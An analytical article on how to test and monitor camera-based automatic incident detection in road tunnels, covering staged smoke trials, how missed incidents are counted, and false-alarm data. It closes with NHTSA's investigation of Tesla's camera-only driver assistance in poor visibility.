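| The installed system raises the alarm in time | Staged trials in cold smoke with K measured along the line of sight, plus a few in hot smoke |
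| The false alarm limit holds | At least 60 camera-days in traffic without a false pedestrian alarm, or a longer period with a few |
| The warning comes early enough | Runs in which smoke thickens slowly and quickly until the detector fails |
| The operator receives the alarm | Trials with all filters on and several incidents at once |

A type approval would add little to this table. It could show that the camera withstands heat and vibration and reports a blocked lens, so the owner would not have to repeat those tests. The legal documents could give the supplier's stated limits, and a stated limit of K = 0.03 would make further evaluation unnecessary.

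As with other staged incidents, 29 independent trials without a miss would support a detection rate of 90%. If those trials are divided about equally among people standing, sitting and lying down, they support that rate only for that mix of postures. Claiming 90% for each posture takes 87 trials without a miss, 29 for each. The trials should also concentrate on the middle of each stretch and the strip below the cameras, since detections close to a lens would hide the system's weakness.

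Suppose the system detects 28 of 30 people at K = 0.06. The measured rate is 93%, but the true rate could be about 80%, so the result does not support the claim. If the system detects all 30 people at K = 0.04, the claim holds down to a visibility of 75 metres. The owner can then improve the system and retest it, or keep it and close the tunnel at 75 metres instead of 50. The second option requires more closures, but it keeps the tunnel open only at visibilities where the tests support the claim.

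If the supplier retrains the network, the smoke trials and the false alarm count are no longer valid, but the stopping distances and the contrast calculation still are. The contract should therefore state which tests the supplier has to repeat after an update, and who decides whether a change is small enough to skip them.

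## Records from systems in service

Approvals and staged tests describe a system when it is new. It then runs for years in real traffic while its windows get dirty, its cameras shift and its software changes. Records from these years reflect real conditions, but they do not come from a planned experiment and contain almost no evidence of the incidents the system missed.

### Detection in French tunnels

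According to CETU, video surveillance combined with AID detects more significant incidents in French tunnels than any other method. It detected 40 to 60% of them, depending on the year, based on the centre's database of breakdowns and accidents for 2014 to 2020.

This share is not a detection rate, because the database presumably credits each incident to whatever reported it first, which could also be an emergency phone or a patrol. If AID raises an alarm for 90 of 100 incidents, but a phone call or a patrol comes first in 40 of those cases, AID's share is 50% although it detects 90%. A system that detects only 50 incidents but always reports them first would have the same share. Incidents that nobody noticed are missing from the database. The share is better evidence of how much operators depend on video. If smoke blocked the cameras' view, operators would have to rely on the sources that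 are now credited with only about half of the incidents.

CETU also tested AID during inspections of more than 40 tunnels between 2011 and 2023, and found a considerable gap between expected and measured performance. Its guide doesn't give the size of the gap or the number of tunnels that fell short, so readers can't calculate a typical detection rate from it. The finding is still important because it covers many tunnels and comes from a public body that doesn't sell detection systems.

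Some of the gap may have existed from the start. Inspectors check for alarms on the operator's usual screen, with the everyday filters on, and CETU reports that the whole chain commonly performs worse than the AID system alone. If the expected figure came from the AID software's own log, a faulty link or an overly broad filter could explain part of the difference. The rest would be a decline in performance, and the owner would need to check the cameras and settings to find the cause.

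### Declines that nobody notices

Operators usually notice quickly when AID fails completely, but CETU found that a serious decline can go unnoticed for a very long time. The faults it cites include a housing window covered in dirt and a camera that has moved, so that the zones drawn on its picture no longer match the road. An older analyser may then examine the wrong strip of road. A neural network that searches the whole picture could still find a stopped car but assign it to the wrong lane.

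Operators are less likely to notice an increase in misses than an increase in false alarms, because misses leave them with fewer alarms to handle. In a tunnel with 50 cameras and one incident a day, each camera has an incident in view about once every 50 days. If one camera stops detecting anything and someone notices one in five misses, it takes 250 days on average for anyone to notice a miss on that camera.

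A decline across the whole tunnel is only slightly easier to notice. If the detection rate falls from 95% to 60%, misses rise from one every 20 days to two every five days. If staff notice one miss in five, they would notice one about every 12 days instead of every 100. Five operators sharing the shifts equally would each notice one about every two months, so each would have little reason to suspect a pattern.

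The pattern becomes visible only if everyone records misses in the same place. CETU recommends a running log of all incidents, including routine ones such as a patrol car stopping. It adds that the log must not take too much work, or staff will stop keeping it. When tunnels are compared, one with a careful log may appear to have more misses than one where nobody writes them down.

### Counting missed incidents

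To find a miss, the owner needs a source of information other than the AID system. CETU lists several, and each covers only some incidents:

| Source | What it can reveal | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency phones and door contacts | People who have left their cars to seek help | People who stay in or beside their cars |
| Smoke-density meters and pollution sensors | Smoke and exhaust fumes | Pedestrians, stopped cars and smoke that has not reached the sensor |
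| Operators and their log | Incidents that someone saw or heard about | Incidents on screens that nobody was watching |
| Full review of recordings | Anything visible in the picture | People hidden by smoke or darkness |
| Staged incidents | The response to a chosen event | Conditions that nobody staged |

Another source could be eCall, the system with which a car calls the emergency services after a crash. Netten, Baan and colleagues studied incident detection for six national road authorities and expected eCall to report almost all major accidents after 2020 (*RAIDER Summary Report with Final Results and Recommendations*, 2013). The calls could help an owner check for missed crashes, but not for missed breakdowns or pedestrians.

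Comparing two lists gives an estimate of the number of incidents that appear on neither. Let A be the number of real incidents in the AID log, B the number on a list from other sources, and M the number on both. If the two lists are independent, then:

Detection rate ≈ M / B

Total number of incidents ≈ A × B / M

Suppose the AID log has 80 real incidents, the other sources list 40, and 30 appear on both. The estimated detection rate is 30/40, or 75%. The estimated total is about 107 incidents, and the two lists together contain 90, so about 17 would be on neither. With only 40 incidents on the other sources' list, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 59% to 87%.

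The lists are rarely independent. Operators often look at a camera because AID has just raised an alarm, so their log may consist mainly of incidents that AID found. The estimated detection rate would then be too high. The log should record what first alerted the operator, and the comparison should leave out entries prompted by AID. Smoke causes the same bias because it can hide an incident from both the analyser and the operator. Phones and door contacts don't depend on the picture, so they are more useful in smoke.

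An early trial of EVA, an autonomous video system for tunnels, recorded 843 incidents over 1,872 hours, or 78 days. EVA reportedly detected 100% of them, with one false alarm every 84 hours, or about 22 in total. The value of this result depends on how the incidents were identified. If observers found all 843 independently of EVA, the result supports a detection rate of at least 99.6%. If the incidents came only from EVA's own alarms, the rate would have been 100% however many it missed.

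A second EVA trial, run to look for hardware faults, recorded 243 incidents in two months, or about four a day, compared with nearly eleven a day in the first trial. The traffic or the counting method may have differed, but a log of only the system's own detections can't show whether fewer incidents happened or the system detected fewer of them.

Fires are too rare for any of these methods to work well in a single tunnel. If a tunnel has one fire every five years, recording the 29 consecutive detections that support a detection rate of 90% would take 145 years. Pooling records from forty such tunnels would take less than four years, but their cameras, software and settings would differ, so the combined rate might not apply to any one tunnel. Real fires in which smoke hides people are rarer still, so staged trials remain the main evidence for how well detectors find people in smoke.

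### Inspections and repeated tests

CETU prefers light, frequent checks to large test campaigns years apart, and it suggests using routine work to test AID. When a patrol car stops or a maintenance van parks beside an emergency exit, someone can check later whether AID raised an alarm. Crews who put out or collect traffic cones may also provide a test of wrong-way detection.

Three such stops a week, spread evenly over 50 cameras, would test each camera about every 17 weeks without an extra closure, but the stops would probably cluster at exits and recesses. A patrol car with flashing lights is also easier to see than a dark car with a flat battery, so detecting the patrol car is only weak evidence that the system can handle harder cases. A miss is more informative, because a system that can't detect the patrol car probably has a serious fault.

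Larger test campaigns, held while the tunnel is closed, cover events that routine work doesn't produce, such as fires. CETU recommends testing every type of incident on a representative sample of cameras and running the stopped-vehicle test once on each camera.

An outside organisation also carries out a detailed inspection every six years. A similar inspection a few months after opening provides the reference values. The inspectors test stopped-vehicle and fire detection on every camera and in every lane, while one of them stays in the control room to confirm that the alarms arrive. They also test a few other types of incident that are easy to stage. They report a safety problem if the system performs very poorly on stopped vehicles or fires.

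In a two-lane tunnel with 50 cameras, this means at least 100 staged stops. That is enough to reveal a large decline across the tunnel, but each camera is tested only twice. A camera that detects 60% of stopped cars would pass both tests 36% of the time. Cameras last about ten years, and software can become obsolete after four or five. A camera may therefore go through only one or two of these inspections in its life, and a software version may be replaced before it is inspected at all.

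Each software update to the analysers therefore needs its own test. CETU asks for a few staged incidents after an update, to check that the alarms still reach the operator. This will reveal a broken connection but probably not a moderate drop in the detection rate. If an update lowers that rate from 95% to 80%, the analysers would still detect all of five staged incidents about a third of the time.

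Replaying recorded incidents allows many more trials. CETU accepts this method if the system supports it and the cameras have not changed, and it advises owners to save the videos from the acceptance tests for this purpose. The tester should compare the results clip by clip, because an update can create a new weakness without changing the total. For example, the old and new versions might both detect 190 of 200 incidents, but the new one might miss eight that the old one found. If all eight clips show dark cars in the far lane, the update has made the system worse at detecting dark cars there.

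Replaying recorded clips is particularly useful for smoke. An owner who once filmed a person walking through smoke in the closed tunnel could repeat that test after every update at almost no cost. Replay can't reveal a dirty window or a camera that has moved, because the clips were recorded before the fault.

### False alarms in daily operation

False alarms are much easier to count than misses, and complaints about them are common. Netten and colleagues reported in 2013 that existing roadside systems frequently had too many false alarms, long delays or inaccurate locations. Their report covers induction loops and radar as well as video, mostly on open roads, and predates the spread of neural networks in AID. They also note that performance varies with traffic, weather, light and visibility, so an annual average can hide a month of poor performance.

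CETU lists several causes of false alarms in tunnels that owners can influence, in addition to the light and weather effects that disturb cameras. The operators it consulted said that detecting fallen objects tends to produce recurring false alarms. Dividing the picture into more detection zones can cause more of them, and other equipment, such as an electronic sign that changes its display, may also trigger alarms. If preventive maintenance is inadequate, false alarms can overwhelm operators and make them distrust the system.

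Figures from before and after a change to deep learning are available from Citilog, a company that sells AID systems. Citilog's *Enhancing Automatic Incident Detection (AID) Efficiency with CT-ADL Technology on tunnels* (2024) describes a French tunnel with two tubes, each 330 metres long, and 24 cameras. These are the vendor's own figures, except for the daily totals, which follow from the number of cameras:

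| | Older system | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per camera | One every 3 days | One every 10 days |
| False alarms a day, 24 cameras | 8 | 2.4 |

The company gives the reduction as about 75%, but its rounded frequencies imply 70%. Two thirds of the original false alarms came from light effects, 19% from "vehicle projections" (perhaps shadows or headlight beams) and 14% from water on the road. Much of the road in such short tubes is close to a portal, so light probably causes a smaller share of false alarms in a long tunnel.

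Citilog also reports that the new system eliminated all false pedestrian alarms and 94% of false stopped-vehicle alarms. Even if all eight daily false alarms before the change had been of these two types, fewer than 0.5 a day would have remained. At least three quarters of the remaining false alarms must therefore be of other types, such as smoke or wrong-way driving. The company doesn't say which types, and an owner choosing a system for fire detection would need to know.

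The case study gives neither the length of the two periods nor their seasons, so a change in the sun's height could explain part of the improvement, as in Lee and Shin's field trial. It also does not report missed incidents. Bossu (2014), in *Optimising automatic incident detection (AID) based on image processing*, describes calibration as a compromise between misses, false alarms and delay. A stricter threshold alone could therefore explain the drop in alarms, so the figures are not evidence of safer detection.

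An owner could get a fairer comparison by running both analysers on the same video for several months, with only one connected to the operators, so that sunlight, traffic and incidents are the same for both. The Benelux trial compared different sensors side by side in this way. Each analyser would also reveal some of the other's misses, as in the Guangdong draft code.

### Tesla's driver assistance in reduced visibility

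The most detailed public investigation of a camera system in poor visibility concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which can steer, accelerate and brake but needs the driver's constant supervision. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. Like the poor-picture alarm in a tunnel, a separate degradation detection system is meant to recognise when the cameras' view has become too poor and warn the driver.

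The US regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises the first stage. That stage ended on 18 March 2026, when NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which is more thorough and can lead to a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimates that 3.2 million vehicles are affected, up from 2.4 million in the first stage.

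NHTSA's investigation covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency regards this as a safety concern but has not yet concluded that the cars have a defect.

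A warning just before a crash is of little use. With the same reaction time and braking as in the earlier tunnel example, a driver at 100 km/h needs about 119 metres to stop. At that speed the car covers 119 metres in 4.3 seconds, so the warning would have to come at least 4.3 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. A driver who has stopped paying attention would need it even earlier.

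Tesla began developing an update to the warning system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. The company estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, but this estimate is not a test result.

The latest official step is a letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It contains 24 requests, with answers due by 12 August. Many of them ask for evidence that a tunnel owner would also want from a supplier:

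- how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare
- how long it takes from the first appearance of an obstruction to its recognition and the warning
- how many true and false detections and misses the warning function produced, and at what threshold
- whether changes meant to reduce false braking led to more misses

NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Making a warning less noticeable reduces the annoyance of false alarms but makes real ones easier to overlook. A tunnel owner faces the same trade-off when deciding whether an alarm for poor picture quality should sound in the control room or only appear in a maintenance list.

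The case is strong evidence that a system can lose its view in ordinary conditions without warning the driver in time, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens. NHTSA believes that crashes may be under-reported for part of the period, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search. Even after a crash, it can be unclear whether the system was on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), which still describes the case as an engineering analysis, reports that a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California on 13 October 2026. The driver reportedly said that FSD was engaged, but investigators had not confirmed this.

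Calculating a crash rate also requires the distance driven. NHTSA asks for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would allow a comparison of crashes per mile with FSD on and off. But this mileage isn't broken down by visibility. If people use FSD mostly on clear days, its overall crash rate could be low even if it performed badly in fog. To measure the risk in fog, Tesla would have to record how far its cars drove in fog, including the miles where the system failed to recognise the fog.
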